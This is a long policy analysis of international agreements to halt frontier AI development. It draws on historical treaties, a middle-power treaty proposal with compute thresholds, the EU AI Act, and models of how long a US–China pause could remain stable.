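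A channel for reporting incidents depends most on the country where an incident starts. China kept the SARS outbreak of 2002–03 secret, and the disease spread around the world within weeks. China broke no reporting rule, because the international regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever, but one honest report from it would have helped every other country. Most AI developers with something to report are in the United States and China, so a channel without those two countries would usually carry news only after the harm had reached other countries.

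### Agreements that the United States led

Before 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union carried out most of the world's nuclear tests, many of them above ground. In June 1963, amid a domestic campaign against fallout, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Two months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. All three kept to it, and radioactive carbon in the northern atmosphere, which had almost doubled, began to fall. France went on testing above ground until 1974 and China until 1980, but they conducted far fewer tests.

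After the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the superpowers continued to develop nuclear weapons by moving their tests underground, where they conducted hundreds more. Developers could similarly use better training methods to get around a ban on large AI training runs, which is why MIRI's draft treaty also covers research.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 began with Ireland's 1958 proposal at the United Nations to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, and American and Soviet negotiators later wrote most of the treaty. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier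 AI* (Finke, 2026), India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

This history resembles Amadori's suggestion that a smaller country might start the effort before Washington takes over. It supports that suggestion less than it appears to, because the American government already had its own reasons to fear the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington also helped the treaty by promising to defend many allies that might otherwise have wanted a bomb, and by pressing South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programmes.

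Ozone is the strongest case for American leadership. Factories in many industrial countries made or used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them in aerosols in the late 1970s, as did Canada, Norway, Sweden and Belgium, and it then pressed for a treaty. A 1988 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Barrett reproduces, compared three futures:

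| | No controls | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States for each dollar it spent | – | $65 | $170 |

Self-interest made it easy for the United States to lead efforts to protect the ozone layer. Acting alone would have been an excellent investment for the country, but it would only have delayed most of the damage, so other countries had to act too.

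The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, gave other countries a reason to join. Members could not trade in CFCs with outsiders, and the rule took effect only once at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified the protocol, so a country that stayed out would lose much of its market. From 1990, industrial countries also compensated poorer ones for the cost of complying, and their fund had raised $1.6 billion by the time Barrett wrote. Countries have since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30*. Anomaly adds that good substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, an advantage that treaty design cannot create.

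American leadership achieved much less with biological weapons. The American and Soviet programmes were among the largest in the world. In 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. Britain had already proposed a separate treaty on them, and in 1972 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were among the first to sign a convention banning their development and possession. The convention did not provide for inspections. The United States complied, but the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Moscow did not admit the cause until 1992.

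### Agreements that it stayed out of

In the 1990s, landmines laid mostly by armies and rebel groups were killing civilians in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Bosnia. In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the usual disarmament talks, where a single state could block agreement. Over 120 states signed the treaty in Ottawa the following year. The United States refused, mainly because it wanted to keep mines in Korea. But it had already stopped exporting mines and had hardly used any since the 1991 Gulf War, and it became the largest funder of mine clearance. Countries in the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, though the end of several civil wars contributed.

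Casualties have since risen above 5,000 a year, with wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave the treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Russia's absence mattered most to them, although the United States had also weakened the ban in late 2024 by supplying mines to Ukraine, a member.

The International Criminal Court tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, most of which armies and militias commit outside the United States. The US government voted against the court's founding treaty in 1998, signed it in 2000 and renounced the signature in 2002. It later allowed the UN Security Council to refer the conflict in Darfur to the court and voted to refer Libya. In 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges. The court has about 125 members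 but has convicted only around ten people of the crimes it was created to punish, all of them over conflicts in Africa. Scholars disagree about whether it deters anyone. American hostility has hurt the court, but so have its own members. Mongolia, for instance, received Vladimir Putin in 2024 despite its duty to arrest him.

The Kyoto Protocol is the clearest example of an agreement that failed without the United States. Agreed in 1997, it limited the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 wealthy countries. The United States was then the largest emitter, producing about a quarter of the world's carbon dioxide. President Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, a decision that Times Higher Education's *Prisoners to me, me, me* calls sensible for American self-interest. According to Barrett, Australia stayed out at first, Canada hesitated before joining, and the agreement then needed Russian ratification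 to come into force. The world's carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

It is much less certain that American membership would have saved the Kyoto Protocol, although the United States' absence did weaken it. More than 150 countries had no emissions limits, including China, where emissions grew fastest. Factories could move to those countries, and the protocol had no effective way to deter members from missing their targets or leaving. Barrett thought it might not reduce global emissions at all, even if every party complied.

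The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention sets rules for shipping, fishing and the seabed. The United States has the most powerful navy and one of the largest coastal zones, so it accounts for much of the activity the convention governs. President Reagan refused to sign because of the rules on deep-sea mining, but in 1983 he said the United States would follow the rest and claimed a 200-nautical-mile zone off its coasts. Coastal states now control most of the world's commercial fisheries. Barrett credits this change mainly to custom, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them. Custom could develop without an American signature. The mining rules are less secure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in areas the convention places under an international authority.

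The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. The United States, which stopped testing in 1992, had carried out more tests than any other country. President Clinton was the first leader to sign the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. It can come into force only after 44 named countries, including the United States and China, have ratified it. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea carried out nuclear tests from the end of 1996 to the end of 2025. In the previous half-century, there had been more than 2,000 tests worldwide. The treaty's organisation runs a network of about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests.

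### How often treaties work

Famous treaties may be unrepresentative of treaties in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, looked for every quantitative study of whether a treaty among three or more countries had achieved its aims. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies, of which 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, covering 53 treaties. They converted the results to Z-statistics to put outcomes as different as child labour and trade on one scale, then compared treaties by subject, design and negotiating forum.

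Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. Trade agreements are easier to enforce because a government can withdraw market access from only the country that breaks its promise, whereas nobody can deny a single country a stable climate. Poirier and Hoffman found in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results, while provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. Poirier adds in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties among fewer than about five countries seemed to have more effect than those with hundreds of signatories.

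Some treaties, such as the Montreal Protocol, have succeeded far more than the average suggests. Other successes are hard to detect statistically, because studies normally compare members with non-members and few non-members remain once almost every country has joined. The study also did not compare treaties with and without American membership, so it does not test step 1 directly. But it suggests that most agreements fail for reasons unconnected with who leads them. It also supports MIRI's emphasis on enforcement and on a small governing core, though not the belief that inspections alone will make governments comply.

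Hoffman and colleagues also found larger effects when researchers measured them from a treaty's signature than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiation itself changes governments' behaviour. The Comprehensive Test Ban fits this explanation, since most of the change came without the treaty ever entering into force. Governments may also tend to sign when they have already decided to change course, as the United States had in 1992, in which case the measured effect reflects the earlier decision rather than the treaty.

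### Why some agreements could do without Washington

The agreements that had an effect without American membership seem to have done so because the United States either did little of the harmful activity, as with landmines, or complied without joining, as with most of the law of the sea and the test ban. Neither condition held for the Kyoto Protocol.

| Agreement | American share of the activity | American conduct | Did the activity change as intended? |
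|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Large | Led and complied | Above ground, yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | None of the new nuclear states | Took over the drafting, pressed others | Largely |
| Montreal Protocol | Large | Led and complied | Yes |
| Biological weapons | Large until 1969 | Led and complied | In the United States, but not the Soviet Union |
| Landmines | Small | Stayed out, mostly complied | Yes, with recent reversals |
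| Criminal Court | Small | Stayed out, sometimes opposed it | Unclear |
| Kyoto | Largest emitter | Stayed out, did not comply | No |
| Law of the Sea | Large | Stayed out, mostly complied | Yes, for fisheries |
| Comprehensive test ban | Large | Signed, stopped testing | Yes, with three exceptions |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty complicates this explanation. Its main restrictions applied to countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so on the first condition it might not have needed the United States. But the United States could reward and punish those countries in ways few others could. A state can therefore be important because of its influence over others as well as its own conduct, and the United States is important to AI governance for both reasons.

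An agreement can fail even when the United States accounts for only a small share of what it governs. The United States is the only UN member that has not ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, and nearly all the world's children live elsewhere. Hoffman and colleagues found that the convention was associated with more harm, including increases in child labour, than any other treaty they studied. Poirier and Hoffman suspect that repressive governments signed for diplomatic credit, knowing that they would face few consequences for breaking their promises.

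That convention is a useful check because the nine agreements in the table are hand-picked. They are well known, most concern weapons or the environment, and their outcomes were known before anyone chose them. Nine cases are too few to separate the effect of American membership from differences in cost, design and timing. At most, the few successes refute the claim that nothing works without the United States. They don't give a reliable estimate of how much American absence usually weakens an agreement. American decisions also affect other governments. The statistical model in *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* estimates that American ratification of one environmental treaty makes some states more likely to join others, and can make some less likely.

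For an AI agreement, the American share of AI activity matters more than the size of the American economy. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* scores a treaty's membership by its share of world economic output, which gives the UN biodiversity convention 0.714 out of 1 because the United States is outside. A similar score based on AI compute would give an agreement of every state except the United States 0.28. An AI halt that did not restrain the United States would therefore start from a worse position than the Kyoto Protocol, where the American absence left out about a quarter of the world's emissions.

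The United States could observe a halt without signing it, as it did with nuclear testing after the Senate voted against the test ban treaty. But it would do so only as long as the president wanted to. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear tests, though his energy secretary said these would not involve nuclear explosions. The United States could also leave a treaty, as it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, but it would usually have to give notice first. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, about as long as the fastest frontier data center took to build, so that other members could respond before a rival caught up.

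Informal restraint would also be harder to arrange for AI than for nuclear testing. The American government owned the bombs and the test sites, so a president could end testing by not ordering more. But private companies develop AI, as Scher points out, and see large profits in it. For the United States to observe a halt without formally joining it, a president would need the companies' agreement or the legal power to stop them.

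## Whether other countries could start without Washington

Several treaties worked without American membership because the United States mostly did what they required anyway. Nobody can count on that with a halt to AI development. Amadori of ControlAI and his co-authors have therefore designed a treaty that middle powers could start by themselves, with penalties they hope are severe enough to make joining the better choice for the United States and China. Both superpowers would still have to join eventually, but a campaign for such a treaty outside the United States could be a way to get American participation.

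### How the middle-power treaty would work

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that middle powers are nearly helpless on their own. In its account, once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest. Its lead would grow until it could overpower every rival, unless people lost control of the AI first or a superpower that was falling behind went to war to stop the leader. A middle power has little chance of winning such a race and cannot stop it alone. It can ally with one superpower and hope that its patron wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the patron won without war or loss of control, the ally would have no recourse against anything the patron then did.

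Under the proposed treaty, members would accept limits on training and press all other countries to do the same. The proposal is to take the limits and inspections from MIRI's draft. MIRI's *Summary* of that draft measures training runs in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations that chips perform. Governments would monitor runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴ FLOP. The higher threshold is about a twentieth of what outside researchers think OpenAI used for GPT-4. The rules would cover any cluster with at least the computing power of 16 H100 chips.

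Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to lead the coalition that enforces these limits. Amadori and his co-authors drop that assumption and rely on the following design:

1. The treaty takes effect only once its signatories represent at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of the world's population. Until then, a government can sign without giving up any trade or confronting a superpower on its own.
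2. Members then control exports of AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The authors cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, along with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bars trade in certain chemicals with states outside it.
3. The treaty lists forbidden kinds of research in advance and attaches a penalty to each. As an outsider goes further, members move from tighter export controls to sanctions on particular targets, then to broad embargoes and finally to complete economic isolation.
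4. All members impose each penalty together. Outsiders can predict what will trigger it, and if they retaliate, the whole coalition shares the cost.

Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, this treaty could punish a single country without undoing everyone else's restraint.

The authors expect the coalition to attract more members as it grows, because each new member enlarges its market and makes staying outside more costly. Eventually, they argue, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, because the one left outside would face an embargo by nearly everyone. Both would then do better to cooperate than to race.

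Whether that tipping point exists depends on what a superpower thinks it could win. Let *V* be the value a government puts on winning the race, *p* the chance it gives itself, *C* the cost of the coalition's penalties and *J* the value of joining. The government should join if

*J* > *pV* − *C*

Suppose *V* is 100 and *J* is 10 (invented figures). A government that gives itself a 30% chance of winning will join only if the penalties exceed 20. If better AI raises its estimate to 60%, the penalties must exceed 50. The coalition therefore has to grow fast enough for its penalties to keep up with the superpowers' rising confidence. The authors accept this, and think diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough if the treaty comes early, but that a superpower close to superintelligence might tolerate even complete isolation for a while.

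The formula also shows a problem with the last step. If China joined and stopped its own development, the United States would face heavier penalties but also lose its main competitor, which would raise *p*. Washington would no longer need to race out of fear of China, but it might still race for gain. That would depend on *V*, which would be low or even negative for a government that expected to lose control of a superintelligence.

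### The claim to self-defence

In the most contentious part of the treaty, members would declare that exceptionally dangerous AI research is an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack, which would allow them to claim a right to use force in self-defence in extreme cases. The stated justification is that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but the winner of an AI race might leave nobody able to retaliate.

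Others expect states to use force whether or not a treaty permits it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument that great powers will sabotage a rival's data centers with cyberattacks, or bomb them, because they will fear for their survival if the rival builds superintelligence alone.

International law gives the claim little support. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and governments that read this more broadly usually still require an attack to be imminent. A training run in another country is hard to fit into either reading. The new definition would also not bind the United States or China, because a treaty binds only its members. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying that Iraq would use it to make weapons, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously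 condemned the attack.

The threat would also be hard to carry out, since few middle powers could strike data centers in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Some have nuclear weapons, but the treaty's proponents had conceded in earlier work that a nuclear threat would be shaky here, because its red lines would be vague and it would leave no room for gradual escalation. In an online discussion of the treaty, one of them suggested that economic penalties could slow the superpowers' programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a more serious military deterrent. An attack might still start the war between great powers that the proponents want to prevent. The clause could also drive away members, since a government willing to restrict its trade in chips may not want to endorse a justification for bombing.

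### Who could meet the threshold

The World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for World* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.35 trillion, and its *Population, Total for World* (2026) puts world population at 8.215 billion. Signatories would need a fifth of each, or $23.67 trillion in combined output and 1.643 billion people.

The European Union alone comes close to the first figure, with a GDP of $21.24 trillion in 2025, according to Trading Economics' *European Union* (2026), which uses World Bank data. Either Japan or India could close the gap. Japan's GDP was $4.03 trillion in 2024, according to Statistics Times' *GDP Indicators 2024* (2025), and the World Bank's *Gross Domestic Product for India* (2026) puts India's at $3.96 trillion. Reaching 20% without most of the EU would be much harder. Germany, Japan and India, the three largest national economies after the United States and China,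 together produced only about 11% of world GDP in 2024.

The population test is harder for rich countries to meet. The EU has about 452 million people and Japan 123 million, according to PRIA Technologies' *People and Society*, a copy of the CIA's estimates. That leaves them more than a billion short. India, which had 1,451 million people in 2024 according to Country Compare's *Most populous countries* (2026), could fill the gap alone.

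| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty takes effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 17.9% | 5.5% | No |
| EU and Japan | 21% | 7% | No |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |
| EU, Japan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | Over 21% | 19.2% | No |
| The same six and Mexico | Over 21% | 20.8% | Yes |
| United States alone | 26% | 4% | No |
| China alone | 17% | 17% | No |

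The figures mix two years and two sets of population estimates, but using the CIA's world total instead of the World Bank's changes no result in the table. Adding more rich countries helps only a little. Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 190 million people, so even if all four joined the EU and Japan, the coalition would still need India or four of the largest developing countries.

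It is therefore arithmetically possible to activate the treaty without either superpower, most simply through the EU and India. It is uncertain whether India would agree. The NUS Asia Research Institute sees potential in India as a member of a middle-power coalition but leaves open how much influence it would have. India also co-chaired the 2025 Paris AI summit, which critics accused of promoting AI instead of facing its dangers (Franklin, 2026). Under the treaty, Indian businesses would have to do without many American and Chinese AI services. The Montreal Protocol compensated poorer countries for similar costs, and an AI treaty would probably have to do the same.

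A more serious weakness is that GDP and population do not measure power over AI. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force with ASML on their side but without TSMC or the Korean memory makers. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together have less than a tenth of world GDP and under 3% of the world's people, yet they host most of the chokepoints outside the United States. The Montreal Protocol used a more relevant measure, its members' share of CFC consumption. An AI treaty could similarly use share of chip production, though that would give Taiwan a near-veto. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might be unable to sign, and China would be unlikely to join a treaty that Taiwan had signed.

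### What the chokepoints are worth

The research organisation Forethought published an essay in 2026 about how much these countries could ask for. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence first, which could leave the United States with as much as 99% of world output. But it thinks China could still win the contest, and argues that Washington needs its allies' chips and diplomatic support to prevent this. It therefore recommends that the allies help the United States in return for continued access to its best AI, including for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, Forethought argues, they should be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

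The essay recommends several ways to deter a refusal. Allies could host data centers for American companies, buy large stakes in those companies and build their AI into allied economies, so that the companies would lose money by cutting the allies off. Much later, allies might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke the bargain. A reader added that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still registered in Britain, which could take them over. A takeover would disrupt Google's research but would not give Britain control of Google's data centers in the United States.

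Forethought wants middle powers to have access to advanced AI, whereas the treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence. Forethought's essay does say that middle powers should demand a pause if the United States seems about to dominate everyone, but Forethought expects Washington to refuse if the risk of losing control of AI looks low. Its plan has the allies threaten to supply China, which works because the superpowers are rivals. Under the treaty, the allies would instead withhold chips from both superpowers. The United States would then keep most of its lead, so the threat would put less pressure on it.

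The chokepoints also differ in how fast they would work. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from selling to American customers, factories could keep using the machines they already had for as long as they could get parts and servicing. If TSMC stopped making chips for Nvidia, Nvidia's shipments would fall within months. The effect would also be quick if the Korean memory makers refused to sell. Micron, the remaining supplier, is American, but it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

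Even a complete embargo would leave the United States with the chips it already has, about 12.3 million H100-equivalents by the estimates used earlier. That is enough for more than 120 frontier training runs at once if each takes 100,000 chips. But the American share of world compute would fall from 72% to about 29% in a year if buyers elsewhere took all the new chips and total compute kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. An embargo could therefore end the American lead within a year or two, but it would not stop American development.

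The people who drafted the treaty have themselves argued that superpowers could build their own supply chains within a few years. TSMC already makes some advanced chips in Arizona. American suppliers could also retaliate, because ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources from San Diego, and TSMC needs American design software and equipment. Each side can stop the other's production, so an embargo is a plausible threat but would be very expensive to carry out.

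### Retaliation, protection and defection

The United States would probably deal with the coalition's members individually. A commenter on the treaty objected that Washington could pressure each member and give it a reason to leave early. Trump made a similar threat in August 2025, when he said that countries with digital taxes or regulations that hurt American technology companies would face new tariffs and restrictions on their access to American chips.

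The countries with the most valuable chokepoints are also among those that depend most on American protection. The United States is Taiwan's main arms supplier and keeps about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan. The Netherlands relies on it through NATO. Nothing in the treaty replaces this protection, so a government in Seoul or Taipei would have to weigh the danger from a future superintelligence against the danger from a neighbour that is already armed.

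Some states may also decide they would gain more by picking a side. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American programme of AI data centers. It gave up hopes of full technological independence in return for access to advanced models. Chatham House considers the Emirates a valued partner rather than a vassal, which suggests that the Vassal's Wager can look attractive to a country with resources to offer.

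Middle powers share few interests beyond avoiding permanent dependence on Washington or Beijing, according to Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century*. Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, says they have no coherent basis for alignment, as the German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* reports. As a US official, he has an obvious reason to want them to believe this. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, sees more promise in partnerships that combine different strengths. The chip supply chain is one example, although its members have so far worked together mostly to supply American companies.

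One of the treaty's authors called the point about bilateral pressure a good one, said they had not had time to address it in the first version, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties might hold a coalition together once it existed, but they would make governments more reluctant to join, particularly those that expected the United States to single them out.

The author's main reply was that a government would be much harder to buy off if its leaders believed that even a successful American superintelligence would end their country's independence than if it had signed for prestige or commercial advantage. That is probably right, but the treaty would then need several governments to adopt a view that ControlAI is still trying to spread. The support of some British politicians falls far short of a British cabinet prepared to accept an American embargo for the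 sake of an agreement.

A critic of ControlAI reported contempt for EU rules on Capitol Hill, but that matters less to this plan because members of Congress would have to deal with the effects of a foreign embargo even if they despised it. Their contempt would, however, make it easier for a president to retaliate.

### Rules for everyone who sells in Europe

A government can also influence foreign companies by regulating what they sell in its territory. Franklin proposes that middle powers impose mandatory rules on every AI developer that operates in their markets, including duties to disclose safety practices and report incidents. Developers would comply to keep their customers, even if the US or Chinese government opposed the rules. This approach requires no treaty, and the EU already has such a law.

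The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that must follow strict rules in Europe may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. For example, EU law required phones to have a common charging port, and Apple changed the iPhone worldwide. Other governments may then copy the law, sometimes at the request of companies that already comply.

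Bradford argues that the Brussels effect needs a large market whose government is able and willing to enforce strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it hard to treat one market differently from the rest. AI only partly meets the last condition. A developer can sell different versions in different markets, but it normally trains one model for the whole world, so a safety test before release produces results that apply to all its customers.

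The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it trained the model. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the law presumes that it poses systemic risks. Its developer must then test for those risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. MIRI's draft would ban training above a tenth of that threshold.

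In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model and require its developer to restrict or withdraw it in the EU. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The clearest change in American companies' conduct came before the Commission had these powers. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out one way of complying with the Act. They agreed to assess severe risks under a written framework and to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the Act. It is less clear how much the signatories had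 to change, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already published their own safety frameworks in 2023, and Google did in 2024. For these companies, the Act mainly turned voluntary commitments into duties that a regulator can enforce.

The effect of the enforcement powers themselves is hard to see from outside, because the Commission can start with private discussions and requests for documents, and developers had a year to prepare. A company that made changes to avoid a fine might look much like one that had planned the same changes anyway. Stronger evidence would be an American developer changing or delaying a model worldwide because the Commission required it.

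European privacy law may already have changed how an American AI company treats users outside Europe. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month. Before restoring access, OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to turn off their chat history and keep those conversations out of training. It may have already planned the setting, but the timing suggests that the Italian order at least sped up its release. Meta instead excluded the EU when it released models that handle images in 2024, citing uncertainty about European regulation.

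The AI Act does not limit how much computing power American companies may use to train a model, and they need no permission from Brussels to begin. The Commission can keep a dangerous model off the European market, which would cost its developer money and might make the company more careful with the next one. But the Act's duties depend largely on a model reaching the market, so they would do little to restrain a company that built a superintelligence in the United States and used it only internally.

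## Whether China would match American restraint

Even if the US government stopped American companies from building a superintelligence, Chinese developers could continue. Most detailed proposals therefore treat both the United States and China as indispensable, and they work only if China stops when the United States does.

### Agreements built on two governments

In the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. The council would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. In an emergency, a technical body could adjust the limits immediately, and the change would last 30 days unless the council objected.

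The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its R1 model, four times as much as the draft would permit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could legally train another at that scale.

Neither government would have to take the other's word for anything. Verification would involve four tasks:

1. Governments find existing AI chips through company reports, supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers.
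2. They track new chips from the few factories that make them.
3. They confine large clusters to monitored facilities, where inspectors check whether the chips are running existing models or training new ones.
4. They look for banned research by interviewing researchers, placing auditors in selected organisations and protecting people who report violations.

Scher and colleagues admit that this would take away the United States' technological lead and might expose sensitive information to inspectors. They accept both drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. An official who doubted that danger would have much less reason to accept them, although the draft's supporters hope that fears about unemployment, misuse or war might persuade some doubters.

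To manage holdouts, MIRI wants the coalition to include Taiwan, the Netherlands and other countries that control chokepoints in the chip supply chain. Holdouts could not buy new chips or rent the coalition's chips for forbidden work, and their existing chips would wear out. The coalition's citizens and companies could not fund banned research, teach it or otherwise assist it anywhere. States that joined would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses. A state that persisted with banned research would face sanctions, then cyberattacks on its project, and eventually the seizure or disabling of its hardware.

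MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with countries that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea's example is discouraging because it built the bomb despite heavy sanctions, and MIRI believes that a single superintelligence outside human control would be enough to undo everyone else's caution. The coalition would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, since North Korea could make its own plutonium but a country outside the present supply chain could not make advanced AI chips for many years.

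These measures would work badly against China, which makes its own chips and could retaliate with nuclear weapons if its data centers were attacked. The coalition therefore has to include China.

Plan A, a proposal from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on the same two governments but schedules the halt much later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement between the United States and China in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its compute and make its research transparent, and inspectors would count chips and audit the data centers used for training.

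MIRI wants to stop before AI systems can automate AI research. Plan A would give governments years to develop inspections and get used to working together, but chips and efficient training methods would meanwhile spread, which Barnett warns against.

### How long a pause could last

A pause between rivals is stable only if neither side gains by cheating. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out what that requires. Suppose both countries stop, but China secretly resumes and needs 12 months to reach the level at which the United States stopped. If inspectors discover this after two months, the United States has ten months to restart its own programme before it loses its lead. If China needs only three months and inspectors still take two to discover it, the United States has one month.

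The agreement can therefore hold only while

*W*(*t*) ≥ *R*

where *W*(*t*) is how many months a country that began cheating *t* months into the pause would need to catch up, and *R* is the shortest catch-up time that the two countries can afford to guard against. A shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's main example, *R* is 6.89 months.

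*W* shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey the rules, because both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a country that cheats later can use far more computing power.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 18.9 | 6.89 | Only just |
| 24 | 5.74 | No |

In this example the agreement can last about 19 months. It could last 25.5 months if both countries also carried out the same verified safety research, because cooperation would then be worth more and cheating would be worth less. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, but doubling the cost would rule out an agreement from the start. Plan A's pause is meant to last 60 months.

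Only growth in compute changes this timeline, so governments could hold it fixed by freezing the number of chips as well as restricting their use. China would find that condition hard to accept because it would also freeze the American advantage in chips.

An agreement between more evenly matched countries needs closer monitoring. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. American chip sales to China would therefore make a later pause harder to maintain. Export controls would make it easier, but they also give Beijing a grievance and a reason to distrust an American offer to pause.

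The dates are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumed how much each government would value winning. The model includes the resources that monitoring uses but not the security risk of letting a rival's inspectors in. Racing remains a stable outcome even when the condition holds, because each country has reason to race if it expects the other to. The test can identify agreements that would break down, but governments might not make an agreement that passes it.

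### Whether an American pause would slow China

Representative Greg Casar, who with Bernie Sanders proposed the bill to ban superintelligence, does not think the United States has to wait for China. He argues that an American pause would slow Chinese developers too, because their models learn from American ones.

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind at the start of an American pause gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader, and the rest from its own research. It has less to learn from the leader as it closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. Gan's figures imply that by then it would be advancing at about two-fifths of its speed at the start of the pause. If the leader remained paused, the follower would need roughly another year to regain that initial speed through its own research.

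But Gan derived the 81% from the assumption that catching up would take 12 months. It is an estimate of how much Chinese developers would have to be learning from American ones for Casar's argument to work, not a measurement of how much they do learn.

There is some indirect evidence that Chinese companies learn a good deal from American models. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". According to The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026), he combined this with calls for tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation. He presumably thinks that Chinese companies gain from training on American models' answers, though Anthropic would also benefit commercially from having fewer imitators.

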